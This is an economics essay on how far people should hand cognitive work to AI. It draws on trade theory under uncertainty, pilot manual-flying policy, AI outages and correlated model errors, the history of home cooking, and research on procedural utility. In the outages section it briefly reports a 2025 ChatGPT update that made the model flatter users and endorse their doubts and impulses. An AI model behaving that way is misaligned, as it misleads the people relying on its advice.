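The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) likewise wants pilots to stay able to fly when the autopilot fails. In 2013 it asked airlines to encourage manual flying in suitable conditions, such as when pilots had little else to do, and the European regulator published its own advice that year. Neither regulator asked airlines to give up the autopilot. Airlines also have pilots practise emergencies in simulators, which is cheaper and safer than practising in the air. When practice is cheaper, more of it is worthwhile.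 In the earlier example, the second hour would be worthwhile if a simulator cut its cost from $10 to $7.

Advice alone may not achieve much. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

Pilots have a stronger reason to practice than most people who use AI. When an autopilot disconnects, they have seconds to respond, which is too little time to consult a manual or a retired colleague. A translator who loses her AI system for a week can work more slowly or ask for more time.

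### Security as a pretext

Almost any industry can claim that the country would need it in an emergency. In 2018 the United States cited national security when it put tariffs on steel and aluminium imports, including those from allies such as Canada. WTO panels ruled in 2022 that there was no emergency of the kind Article XXI requires, and the United States rejected the rulings. In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the United States asks other members to agree on a new interpretation of the article. Under the wording in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), each government would decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and a panel would only note that it had invoked the exception. That would remove the safeguard that the 2019 panel found in the text.

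Protection can also last for generations without preserving much capacity. The Jones Act of 1920, like the earlier Navigation Acts, restricts shipping to protect a national fleet. It reserves cargo between American ports for ships that Americans build, own and mostly crew, but American yards build less than 1 percent of the world's merchant tonnage. Supporters reply that without the law there would be even fewer American yards and sailors.

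Doctors, lawyers and translators who want to keep AI out of their work have an obvious interest in calling their skills essential, though they may be right. With Arad and Hillman's rule, everyone else can at least ask them how likely the failure is, how much loss continued practice would prevent, and what would be given up in the meantime. The rule also limits what they can demand. If radiologists need to read a tenth of all scans unaided to stay ready for an outage, that doesn't justify keeping AI away from the other nine-tenths.

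### Chinese models in American companies

In a joint report on November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warn on security grounds that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. They compare this with the spread of telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They also point out that some Chinese developers' new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

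Much of this follows Arad and Hillman's reasoning. A company saves money by using a Chinese model and has little reason to consider the risk to the country. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Smalley's (2026) *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, expects companies to ignore security whenever that lowers their initial costs. The chairs' main remedy is also close to a production subsidy. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, they want the government to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and have its agencies use their products. A tariff would hardly work, since many Chinese models are free to download. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

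How much such a reserve would save depends on how hard the models are to replace. The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could move most other uses almost immediately. That makes the comparison with Huawei less convincing for most of what DoorDash does. But a company can switch quickly only if someone still makes a good alternative, and the chairs want to make sure that someone in America makes one.

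The chairs also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models and of releasing systems that can carry out cyberattacks. Those charges may justify restrictions, but they don't concern an interruption of supply, and a reserve of American models wouldn't address them. American AI companies would profit from both the subsidies and the bans, so the chairs' proposals deserve the same scrutiny as a steelmaker's request for a tariff.

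The chairs want to preserve the ability to build AI models in the United States. That ability would help DoorDash if Chinese developers stopped releasing new models, but it wouldn't help a hospital that had lost all its AI systems and whose doctors could no longer work without them.

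## Full specialization under uncertainty

An AI service can fail its users even when nobody wants to exploit them or cut them off. Ricardo's example leaves out such accidents, because England and Portugal know before they start work how much wine a given amount of cloth will buy. In the 1970s, economists began to model trade between producers who must commit to what they will make before they know what it will buy.

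### Choosing before the outcome is known

*Uncertainty, Trade, and Capital Flows in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Cuddington, Liang and Lu, 1995) reviews this work, including papers by Murray Kemp and Nissan Liviatan (1973) and Stephen Turnovsky (1974). In Turnovsky's model, people divide their labour between two industries before they learn how productive each will be and what its goods will sell for. He says that a country has a comparative advantage in the industry where labour earns more on average. Cautious people may still put some labour into the other industry.

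Suppose a consultant must decide in January how to divide her working year. Work she can do without AI earns $100 a day. Work that depends on AI earns $200 a day in a year when AI works well for her and $40 when it doesn't. Good and bad years are equally likely, so AI-dependent work averages $120 a day. Suppose also that she is cautious enough to refuse any 50-50 bet that would either double her income or cut it by more than half.

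| Share of her time on AI-dependent work | Good year | Bad year | Average | Steady income she would like equally well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| One third | $133 | $80 | $107 | $103 |
| Two thirds | $167 | $60 | $113 | $100 |
| All | $200 | $40 | $120 | $89 |

One third is her best choice. Full specialization has the highest average, but she would rather have no AI-dependent work at all. Let a be the average return on the risky work, as a multiple of the safe return, and let g be how far the return rises or falls from that average. For someone this cautious, the best share is

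(a − 1)/(g² − (a − 1)²),

or all of her time if the formula gives more than 1. Here a is 1.2 and g is 0.8. If a bad year still brought in more than about $71 a day, with the same average, she would specialize fully.

She divides her time only because she has to choose before she knows what kind of year it will be. If she could switch after finding out, she would specialize fully either way and earn $200 or $100.

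People who can produce everything they consume can divide their labour exactly as they would without trade, and then trade only if the price suits them. For this reason, Allen and Atkin (2022) find in *Volatility and the Gains from Trade* that trade always benefits the farmers in their basic model, however uncertain the harvest. The same reasoning counts against Turnovsky's other claim, that uncertain prices could make the expected gain from trade negative. Caution alone therefore limits how much a person should specialize, but doesn't make trade harmful.

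### How free trade can hurt everyone

Trade can do harm when many people's choices change the prices they all face. Newbery and Stiglitz (1984) showed in *Pareto Inferior Trade* that free trade between two risky economies can leave everyone worse off than no trade. In their model, farmers in two regions choose between a risky crop and a safe one, and nobody can buy insurance. The risky crop does well in one region whenever it does badly in the other.

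Suppose each farmer has 10 hectares. A hectare of the safe crop always yields 10 sacks, while a hectare of the risky crop yields 18 sacks in a good year and 2 in a bad one. Consumers spend $50 a year per farmer on each crop, whatever the price.

Without trade, a farmer plants 5 hectares of each crop. In a good year the farmer sells 90 sacks of the risky crop at 56 cents each, and in a bad year 10 sacks at $5 each. The risky crop brings in $50 either way, so the farmer always earns $100 in total. The price changes protect farmers' income, and consumers bear the risk by getting less of the crop in bad years.

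With free trade, the two regions' combined harvest is the same every year, so the price no longer rises when one region's harvest fails. If farmers kept planting 5 hectares of each crop, a sack would always cost $1, and the risky crop would bring in $90 in a good year and $10 in a bad one.

Farmers respond by planting less of the risky crop, but this doesn't protect them as a group. Consumers still spend $50 per farmer on the crop, so its price rises as the supply shrinks, and farmers' total income still swings between $140 and $60. They stop cutting back when the higher average return makes up for the risk. If an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a farmer whose income has halved, they stop at 2.4 hectares.

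| | No trade | Free trade |
|---|---|---|
| Land under the risky crop | 5 hectares | 2.4 hectares |
| Farmer's income, good year and bad year | $100 and $100 | $140 and $60 |
| Risky crop for consumers, good year and bad year | 90 and 10 sacks | 24 and 24 sacks |
| Safe crop for consumers | 50 sacks | 76 sacks |
| Consumers' average welfare | 44.7 | 42.7 |

The last row measures consumers' welfare as the square root of the sacks of one crop times the sacks of the other, which fits consumers who spend equally on both. Farmers earn $100 on average with or without trade, but with trade their income is so uncertain that they would accept a steady $78 instead. Trade gives consumers the same amount every year, but so little of the risky crop that they are worse off too. If farmers had kept planting 5 hectares of the risky crop, consumers' welfare would have risen to 50.

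The result depends on rather special conditions. If these farmers were only as cautious as the consultant, they would keep 4 hectares of the risky crop, and consumers would gain. If the crop failed in both regions at once, its price would still rise and protect farmers. Allen and Atkin point out that Newbery and Stiglitz also assumed that farmers don't eat what they grow.

Hiramatsu and Saito, in *Revisiting Pareto Inferior Trade with a Stochastic Ricardian Model and Transaction Cost*, dropped that last assumption and found that free trade raised everyone's expected welfare from 0.483 to 0.5 on their scale. But welfare on that scale doubles whenever income doubles, so their farmers don't mind an uncertain income in itself, and this removes much of what had made trade harmful.

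Newbery and Stiglitz show in *Pareto inferior trade and optimal trade policy* that even where free trade hurts everyone, allowing some trade can make everyone better off than banning it.

Allen and Atkin looked for the same mechanism in India, using 40 years of data on 15 crops in 311 districts. As highways improved, local prices responded less to local harvests, and farmers moved towards crops with steadier yields, especially where they had little access to banks. But the gains from trade were larger than the harm from risk. The highways alone raised farmers' welfare by an estimated 2.3 percent. Adding new rural banks brought the estimated gain to 4.4 percent, because farmers who could save and borrow were willing to grow riskier and more profitable crops.

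### Sharing the risk instead of the work

In the farming example, each farmer with a good harvest could pay $40 to one with a bad harvest. Everyone would again earn a steady $100, farmers would go back to planting 5 hectares of each crop, and consumers would have 50 sacks of each crop every year. Kemp and Kar-yiu Wong proved in 1991 that a government can always find transfers that restore the gains from trade in cases like this. Kemp (1995), *The gains from trade and the gains from aid*, reprints their paper. As with losses from imports, a government may not actually pay the compensation.

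Farmers could also arrange this themselves by owning half of each other's harvests. Grossman and Razin (1983) explain in *International Capital Movements Under Uncertainty* that many of the discouraging results of the 1970s came from assuming that countries had no way to share risk. People who can buy shares in foreign industries can spread their investments while specializing fully in their work. If the consultant could sell her uncertain income for its average value, she would do only AI-dependent work and have a steady $120 a day.

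Borrowing is a partial substitute. In Cuddington and colleagues' model, people can carry gains and losses over from one year to the next. If the consultant had two years ahead of her and could borrow without interest, she would spend two thirds of the first year on AI-dependent work instead of one third.

Cole and Obstfeld's *Commodity Trade and International Risk Sharing* (1989) estimates that countries would probably lose no more than 0.15 percent of output a year if they couldn't invest in each other. But it assumes that people within each country already share their risks, and a consultant who works alone has nobody to share the losses of a bad year with.

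### What carries over to AI

The crop-price mechanism doesn't apply directly to cognitive work. A translator whose AI fails for a week can't count on higher rates to make up for it, because her competitors' AI may still be working. If everyone's AI failed at once, people who could work without it might charge more, which would give them some reason to keep their skills. But many would have agreed their prices beforehand.

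The need to choose in advance does carry over. A customer can cancel a subscription within a month, but may need years to learn to read scans or draft contracts. The choice also affects later abilities, as in Redding's model. Feeney (1993), in *International Market Interdependence and Learning-by-Doing in a Risky World*, adds that people who cannot share risk divide their labour differently, which changes what their country is good at later.

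Insurance is also missing for much of what could go wrong. A firm may be able to insure against a few days of lost business, but an insurer will be wary of a failure that affects all its customers at once. It would also struggle to insure a person's skill, since it couldn't easily tell whether she had lost it through bad luck or neglect. Shares in AI companies could replace some of the income a hospital loses during an outage, but not the diagnoses its patients miss. In Newbery and Stiglitz's model, by contrast, farmers need only money, so insurance can fully compensate them.

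### Outages, withdrawn models and shared errors

On December 11, 2024, OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT, were down for more than four hours after the company installed new monitoring software that overloaded its systems. An outage that long is a nuisance to someone writing a report, but it could be dangerous in an emergency department that had only AI to read its scans.

A withdrawn model may be gone for much longer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company was ordered on June 12, 2026, to cut off every foreign national from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it had to disable both for all customers. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Customers lost the models even though the government wasn't trying to extract anything from them. The harm was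 probably limited, since the two models had come out only three days earlier (Stan, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026) and Anthropic's other models kept working. Customers would have lost far more if they had spent three years building their work around a model.

A company can also decide to hold back its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in November that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it had delayed training too. The pause may be good for the public, and people who are content with current models lose nothing. But it matters to someone who stopped practising a skill because she expected the next model to be good enough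 to replace it. Another supplier may have a new model she can use, but Amodei also wants legislation to slow down frontier AI, which would delay several suppliers at once.

Errors are a different kind of failure because the service keeps running and users may not notice them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's model that made it flatter people and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company began to undo the change three days later, but by then a very large number of people had received advice with the same bias.

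Shared errors are worse than independent ones because they don't cancel out. Suppose 100 shops of equal size each forecast how much stock they need, and each forecast is typically off by 10 percent. If the errors are independent, the shops' combined order will typically be off by about 1 percent. If all the shops use the same model and it makes the same mistake for each, the combined order will typically be off by 10 percent.

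### Several suppliers or human skill

A second AI supplier is usually a cheaper hedge against ordinary outages than practice at working without AI. Suppose the consultant loses AI for 20 hours a year, at a cost of $100 an hour. A second subscription costs $240 a year and works for 18 of those hours, saving her $1,800. Practicing for an hour a week costs her $520 a year and halves the cost of each hour without AI. That saves her $1,000, or only $100 if she already has the second subscription.

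The second supplier must be able to work when the first one can't. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A backup that is reliable for one customer may also fail if everyone turns to it at once. The consultant needs a model on her own computer or some ability to do the work unaided to guard against failures like these, and she can use Arad and Hillman's rule to decide how much to practise.

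Using several AI suppliers gives less protection against errors when their models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

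Suppose two models each get 5 percent of questions wrong, and when the first is wrong, the second is also wrong 40 percent of the time. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of the cases where both are wrong, a user who compares their answers will miss 1.2 errors in every 100 questions. If the models' errors were independent, she would miss only 0.15. She still catches 76 percent of the first model's errors, almost as many as the skilled checker in the earlier example, and in much less time.

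The two models will give different answers to about 7 questions in 100, and someone has to decide which answer is right, if either is. A user who has kept some skill can check those 7 questions and leave the other 93 unchecked. A user who hasn't could use a third model to break the tie, but if two of the three make the same mistake, the majority answer will be wrong even when the remaining model is right.

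## Home cooking as a case of outsourced household work

In the 1960s, American families did most of their own cooking. Factories, supermarkets and restaurants have since taken over much of it, though families still do some themselves. Surveys have recorded how people's time and diets changed.

### What a dinner costs

Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, treated the household as a "small factory" that combines goods and time to produce what people want. A dinner takes ingredients and an hour at the stove, just as seeing a play takes a ticket and an evening. The full cost of a dinner is

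p + w·t,

where p is the money it takes, t is the hours it takes and w is what the person could earn in an hour.

Suppose a home-cooked dinner takes $8 of ingredients and an hour, and a bought one takes $20 and 15 minutes.

| Hourly wage | Full cost, home-cooked | Full cost, bought |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | $20 | $23 |
| $16 | $24 | $24 |
| $24 | $32 | $26 |

Above a wage of $16 an hour, buying dinner is cheaper once time is counted, even though it costs two and a half times as much money. Higher wages therefore give people a reason to buy meals, as do lower prices for ready-made food. In Becker's example, a mother takes a job when her time becomes more valuable and starts using pre-cooked food. An inheritance would also make her richer, but it wouldn't change what she could earn in an hour.

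Work can also move back into the home. In the 1920s, American barbers earned an important part of their income from shaving customers. By the 1950s, safety razors and electric razors had made it quicker for men to shave themselves, and barbers had lost almost all of that business.

Becker applied comparative advantage within families, arguing that whoever is relatively better at earning money should do less of the housework. But if employers pay women less than men for the same work, this rule means that women do the cooking, and their years of practice then make the arrangement look efficient.

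Cooking time also depends on skill. If someone is out of practice and needs 90 minutes to make dinner, cooking is cheaper for her only when her wage is below $9.60 an hour. If her pay fell to $12, she would keep buying dinners that she would have cooked when she was faster.

### Less cooking, then somewhat more

*Trends in US home food preparation and consumption* (Smith, Ng and Popkin, 2013) combined six surveys of how Americans spent their time with six surveys of what they ate. *Trends in Home Cooking among United States Adults from 2003 to 2023* (Ewoldt, Ng and colleagues, 2025) continued the record to 2023, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) has figures for 2025. The table gives the share of people who prepared food or cleaned up afterwards on an average day, and how long those people spent on it.

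| | 1965–66 | 1992–95 | 2007–08 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who cooked | 92% | 67% | 68% | 72% | 72% |
| Their time, in minutes | 113 | 65 | 66 | 71 | 76 |
| Men who cooked | 29% | 38% | 42% | 52% | 58% |
| Their time, in minutes | 37 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 53 |

An average woman and an average man together spent about 115 minutes a day cooking in 1965–66, 63 in 2007–08 and 85 in 2025, counting people who didn't cook at all. Some of the increase after 2007–08 comes from a change in the ages covered. The first three columns cover people aged 19 to 60, while the last two include older people, who tend to cook more. But Ewoldt and colleagues used the same age range throughout and still found that the share of men who cooked rose from 36 percent in 2003 to 52 percent in 2023.

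The recovery also began before the pandemic. Taillie (2018), in *Who's cooking?*, found that the share of college-educated men who cooked had risen from 38 percent in 2003 to 52 percent in 2016. This fits poorly with a simple reading of Becker, which implies that graduates should cook less because their time is worth more than most people's. Ewoldt and colleagues suggest that graduates care more about health when they choose food. Graduates may also enjoy cooking, which would make the time they spend on it partly leisure.

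The recent figures for cooking include tasks that aren't strictly cooking, such as pouring drinks and setting the table, but leave out the time a stew simmers while the cook does something else. Smith and colleagues found that food from the home supply still provided 65 to 72 percent of calories in 2007–08, depending on income. But they counted everything people bought in a shop as home food, including frozen pizza.

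### Whether people forgot how to cook

None of these surveys tested cooking ability. Smith and colleagues think that lost skill may explain part of the decline, because schools taught less home economics and parents who rarely cook are unlikely to teach their children. But they point out that the classes declined mostly after cooking had, and that nobody can evaluate the US population's cooking skills without national data. People could be spending less time cooking because they have lost skills or because appliances such as microwaves save them time.

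Food researchers have argued for decades about the effects of outsourcing home cooking. In 2001 Tim Lang and Martin Caraher described a "culinary transition" in Britain, a fundamental change in the skills people need to put a meal on the table. They worried that people who can't cook have less control over what they eat. JoAnn Jaffe and Michael Gertler argued in 2006 that consumers had also lost much of the knowledge they need to judge the quality of food, partly because the food industry benefits when they lack it.

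On the other side, Frances Short interviewed home cooks for *Kitchen Secrets* (2006) and concluded that critics define skill too narrowly. Making pastry by hand is a skill, but so is having a meal for four fussy people ready at the same time, even when the pastry comes from a shop. Angela Meah and Matt Watson (2011) compared generations within English families and found that the older ones were not models of good cooking or hygiene, and that people take up and drop cooking at different points in their lives. Their evidence came mainly from two families, so it can show that there are exceptions to the story of steady decline, but not how common they are.

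The two sides mean partly different things by skill. Fewer people can probably pluck a chicken or make pastry now, but it is much less clear that fewer can feed a household. To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same cooking tests to comparable groups of people decades apart.

### The time people gained

The saving in women's time is much better documented. *Why Have Americans Become More Obese?* (Cutler, Glaeser and Shapiro, 2003) reports that married women without jobs spent 138 minutes a day cooking and cleaning up in 1965 and 69 in 1995, while the time for married women with jobs fell from 85 minutes to 41. Since the time halved in both groups, women's move into paid work can't be the whole explanation. The paper attributes the drop to better freezing, packaging and preservatives, along with the microwave, which 8 percent of households owned in 1978 and 83 percent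 in 1999. Smaller families and later marriage probably contributed too. Not all of the freed time went to work or rest, since adults' television watching rose by about an hour a day over the same thirty years.

In *Want to be happier?*, Whillans and Dunn (2017) recommend buying time as an "escape hatch" from the pressure of modern life, and expect it to help women who come home from work to a second shift of chores. Their advice rests partly on surveys of more than 6,000 people, in which those who paid for help with disliked tasks were more satisfied with life. It also rests on an experiment in which 60 adults spent $40 on saving time one weekend and $40 on a material purchase another, and were happier after saving time (University of British Columbia, *Using money to buy time linked to increased happiness*).

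The experiment is good causal evidence, but only about people's mood soon after a small purchase. It also compared buying time with buying things, whereas a household deciding whether to cook is choosing between buying a meal and making one and keeping the money.

Larger studies since then have been less encouraging. Lok and Dunn (2022), in *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated …?*, surveyed 15,545 Americans who had applied for loans from one company. Those who bought time were happier than those who didn't by a tenth of a standard deviation, about half the difference between people who gave to charity and people who didn't. Happier people may also be more inclined to buy time and give to charity in the first place.

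Whillans and West (2022), in *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor*, ran a trial with 1,070 working mothers in Kibera, a slum in Nairobi. For three weeks, some received vouchers for cooking or cleaning services, some received the same value in cash, and the rest received nothing. The vouchers reduced the women's unpaid work, but by the end of the study all three groups had improved by about the same amount in well-being, stress and conflict at home, so the vouchers had no detectable lasting benefit. The trial was short, and a family that stops cooking for years might gain more or less.

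### Snacks and weight

Cutler and colleagues blame much of the rise in obesity on the same technology that saved time on cooking. Few people made French fries at home, for example, because peeling, cutting and frying potatoes takes so long. Once factories did the work, fries became the main way Americans ate potatoes.

A typical adult gained 10 to 12 pounds over two decades, which requires only 100 to 150 extra calories a day, about the amount in a can of Pepsi. Between 1977–78 and 1994–96, men's reported intake rose by 268 calories a day and women's by 143. Snacks account for nearly all of this increase, and people ate less at dinner. The weight gain therefore came less from replacing home-cooked dinners than from foods that people had seldom bothered to make themselves.

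The evidence that time savings caused the weight gain is thin. Cutler and colleagues divided adults into eight groups and found that the groups that spent more time cooking in 1965 later gained more weight. But when they counted the cooking time of the whole household, which is more relevant because most married men ate what their wives cooked, the link was weak and not statistically significant. They also found less obesity in countries with more price controls and food regulation, but they had data for at most 22 countries, which differ in many other ways. Obesity has also kept rising since the 1990s, from about 30 percent of American adults around 2000 to about 40 percent in the early 2020s, although cooking had stopped declining.

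There is better evidence that processed food makes people eat more. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health gave 20 adults ultra-processed food for two weeks and minimally processed food for another two. The participants ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They cooked neither diet, so the difference came from the food, not who made it. A household can stop cooking and still eat well if it buys the right meals. *Current Evidence on Dietary Patterns and Consumer Food Choices* reports that people who cook more tend to have better diets, but people who care about their diet may also be more willing to cook.

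Cutler and colleagues still think most people are better off. They estimate that the average person saved 20 minutes a day on preparing food and could work off the extra weight with 15 minutes of exercise. But some people gained weight without saving time, such as married men, whose cooking time had risen slightly. Cutler and colleagues make an exception for people with serious self-control problems, who eat more when food is instantly available and regret it later.

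### What made it tolerable

Households had some protection when they handed over their cooking, and people who delegate cognitive work have only part of it.

Food has many sellers. A family that dislikes one brand of frozen lasagne can switch the same day by buying another brand, eating out, or cooking its own from flour and tomatoes. AI users have fewer suppliers to choose from, and switching can take a business weeks.

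Buyers know at once whether a meal tastes good, but not how it will affect their health in twenty years. Governments have tried to fill that gap with inspections and labels, and the United States has required nutrition labels on most packaged food since 1994. Cognitive work ranges from emails, which the sender can judge by reading them, to analyses whose faults may never be discovered. It is also harder to label. Tins of the same soup are much alike, so a laboratory can test a few and describe them all. An AI system produces a new answer each time, so buyers can learn little about a particular answer from the system's average test score.

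Labels don't help much with self-control, and AI may pose the same problem as snacks. Cutler and colleagues observe that a dieter who would never walk ten minutes for cookies may eat them if the vending machine is ten feet away. Similarly, a student who means to work through a problem herself can now get a complete solution in a few seconds.

People can relearn cooking cheaply. Suppose the person who earns $12 an hour and has slowed to 90 minutes a dinner starts cooking again, and her time falls steadily to 60 minutes over 40 dinners. She averages 75 minutes, so those dinners cost her $23 each, including her time. That is the same as buying them, and she saves $3 on every dinner after that. The worst result is usually a bad meal. Most people also never stop cooking completely, since a majority of both men and women still cook on any given day.

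Some cognitive skills, like cooking, are easy to take up again. Someone who has let AI write her emails can go back to writing them the same day. Reading medical scans is different, because a beginner needs years of supervised practice before anyone can safely rely on her work. A radiologist who had lost the skill might relearn it faster than a beginner, but patients would suffer from her mistakes in the meantime.

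Recipes remain public. American copyright law doesn't protect a list of ingredients, and cookbooks preserve methods that most households no longer use. Textbooks do the same for much cognitive work, and AI, unlike a frozen dinner, can explain a method to anyone who asks. But newer knowledge stays public only if people keep publishing it, and programmers now post less on Stack Overflow. Open-weight models don't solve this problem, because anyone can download one and use it to do the work, but the weights are not instructions a person could follow.

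Home cooks also don't have to compete with anyone. If the neighbours switch to ready meals, a home-cooked dinner still feeds a family just as well, so each household can give up cooking or return to it at its own pace. A translator who returns to working without AI has to accept rates set by competitors who use it. Cooking is therefore a better guide to what happens when people use AI for their own purposes, such as planning a holiday, than to what happens when they use it for work they sell.

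## The value of competence and understanding in accounts of welfare

The sixth premise of the argument for delegation is that only what people produce and consume matters. This excludes the enjoyment that may explain why some graduates cook even though their time is valuable. If people also care about doing the work or understanding the result, following comparative advantage could make their lives worse even if they end up with more goods.

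### Procedural utility

The premise leaves out, among other things, what economists call "procedural utility", the well-being people get from how things come about rather than from what they end up with. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) traces it to three needs that psychologists consider innate: to direct one's own actions, to belong and be respected, and to feel capable. In one study it cites, people in court-ordered arbitration could accept an award or go to trial. The size of the award affected their choice, but much less than whether they thought the procedure was fair.

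*Beyond outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2005) distinguishes between the procedural utility people get from institutions and how others treat them, and the procedural utility they get from activities they value for their own sake. The second is the kind that delegating a task could take away.

Much of the evidence comes from self-employed people. *Being independent raises happiness at work* (Benz and Frey, 2004) compared their job satisfaction with that of employees.

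| | Scale | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1984–2000 | 0 to 10 | 7.24 | 7.45 |
| Britain, 1991–1999 | 1 to 7 | 5.40 | 5.61 |
| Switzerland, 1999 | 0 to 10 | 8.06 | 8.47 |

Self-employed people report modestly higher job satisfaction than employees. In *Being Independent Is a Great Thing* (Frey and Benz, 2003), the gap is about 0.1 standard deviations in Germany, 0.15 in Britain and 0.25 in Switzerland. It remains when Frey and Benz compare people with similar pay, hours, occupations and industries. Higher pay is an unlikely explanation anyway, since the self-employed tend to earn less.

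Cheerful people might be more likely to start businesses, so Benz and Frey also followed the same people over time. Germans and Britons who became self-employed and stayed so gained about 0.4 points, while employees who moved to another firm gained 0.14 points in Germany and 0.07 in Britain. Stable cheerfulness can't explain that difference, but self-selection can still matter because people who try self-employment tend to be those who want to be their own boss. Benz and Frey accept that an employee picked at random might not gain. Lindh (2004), in *Comment on Matthias Benz and Bruno S. Frey*, adds that some people are self-employed only because nobody will hire them.

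The findings are also stronger evidence about the value of independence than about the value of doing the work. In a survey of 23 countries, differences in how independently people could work accounted for the whole gap in Europe and North America. A later paper, *The value of doing what you like* (Benz and Frey, 2008), also attributes part of the gap to more interesting work. But a self-employed consultant who has AI write all her analyses is still her own boss. The evidence therefore suggests that people would resent an employer who dictated how they used AI, but leaves it unclear how much they would miss the tasks themselves.

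### Putting the work into the opportunity cost

In "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished culmination outcomes, which are only the final results, from comprehensive outcomes, which also include how the results came about and who did what. In his example, a guest at a garden party would like the most comfortable chair, but would rather have the host lead them to it than rush to grab it. The culmination outcome is the same either way. Similarly, a finished analysis is a culmination outcome, and whether a consultant or an AI wrote it is part of the comprehensive outcome.

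Sen thought this was compatible with the idea that people maximize something, because they can choose among comprehensive outcomes too. An economist can therefore reply that critics of delegation have merely left something out of the opportunity cost. If the consultant values writing analyses, the writing she gives up is part of the opportunity cost of delegating, and the theorem holds for well-being instead of output.

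Suppose that she works 40 hours a week and needs 20 analyses. As before, she earns $40 an hour in meetings, can write 2 analyses an hour and can buy them from AI for $10 each. Let c be her weekly consumption and s the skill she exercises, measured in hours of writing. Then

c = 40(40 − s) − 10(20 − 2s) = 1,400 − 20s.

Each hour of writing costs her $20, because she loses $40 in meetings and saves $20 on AI. Suppose also that writing is worth something to her in itself, starting at a rate of $50 an hour and falling by $5 with each hour she does. Her well-being, in dollars, is

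u(c, s) = c + 50s − 2.5s².

| Hours of writing | Consumption | Value of the writing itself | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,400 | $0 | $1,400 |
| 3 | $1,340 | $127.50 | $1,467.50 |
| 6 | $1,280 | $210 | $1,490 |
| 10 | $1,200 | $250 | $1,450 |

Her best choice is to write for six hours, the point at which another hour would be worth exactly the $20 it costs. She writes 12 analyses and buys 8. Without AI she would write all 20, so trading makes her better off by $40 a week, as the theorem implies. But if she considered only output and delegated everything, she would be worse off than without AI, despite having $200 more to spend.

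The reply preserves the theorem but changes the advice drawn from it. Even if AI were free, an hour of writing would cost her only the $40 she could earn in meetings, and she would still do two hours of it herself. If meetings paid $70 an hour, she would hand all the writing to the AI. Nobody could work this out from figures on what she and the AI can each produce, because it depends on how much she likes writing.

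She may also dislike some tasks, which is a reason to delegate more than her productivity alone would suggest. Miek Messerschmidt, a mathematician in Johannesburg, told Coda Story that he was relieved when Anthropic's Claude solved a problem that had stumped him, because he could stop pursuing a dead end. He was also disconcerted that Claude had needed less than 30 minutes.

One might object that the reply is empty, since an economist can explain any choice by adding another thing that people value. Frey and colleagues concede that anything people value can count as an "outcome", but note that economists usually mean income and the like. They compare procedural utility to transaction costs, which were always costs but became easier to study once they had a name. The reply also contains a claim that can be false, namely that people left to choose for themselves will keep the right amount of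 work.

### When people choose badly

The consultant can misjudge how much she will miss writing. If she thinks it is worth at most $20 an hour to her, she will delegate it all and lose $90 a week compared with her best choice. People do make this kind of mistake about work. Odermatt, Powdthavee and Stutzer (2021), in *Are newly self-employed overly optimistic about their future well-being?*, compared how satisfied with life Germans expected to be, soon after becoming self-employed, with how satisfied they were five years later. On average they had been too optimistic, even when their businesses survived, while people who had only changed employers had not. Odermatt and colleagues suspect that the newly self-employed were thinking about the business and overlooked the long hours.

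Someone deciding whether to use AI might likewise think about the hours it saves and overlook how the job will feel without the writing. But the Germans' mistake was to overrate working for themselves, so the consultant could just as easily overrate the pleasure of writing her own analyses. She can find out by trying each arrangement for a month, as long as she does so before her skill fades. Odermatt and colleagues also cite research in which people got used to changes in income more than to changes in job prestige, which partly reflects how interesting the work is. If that holds for her, she will get used to the extra money sooner than to the loss of the writing, and she should keep somewhat more of the writing than she feels inclined to.

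Competition can force her to give up the work even if she judges perfectly. Suppose a contract worth an extra $300 a week goes to whichever of two similar consultants handles more meetings, with even odds if they tie. The table shows each consultant's expected well-being.

| | If the other writes for six hours | If the other delegates everything |
|---|---|---|
| She writes for six hours | $1,640 | $1,490 |
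| She delegates everything | $1,700 | $1,550 |

Each does better by delegating, regardless of what the other does, so both delegate and end up $90 worse off than if neither had. The two trainees who competed for a promotion lost skill in the same way. Chess players avoid the problem because their rules forbid computers during a game, which is acceptable because nobody needs the game to be as good as possible. A profession could adopt a similar rule, but its clients would be worse off. Patients, for example, need the best available diagnosis.

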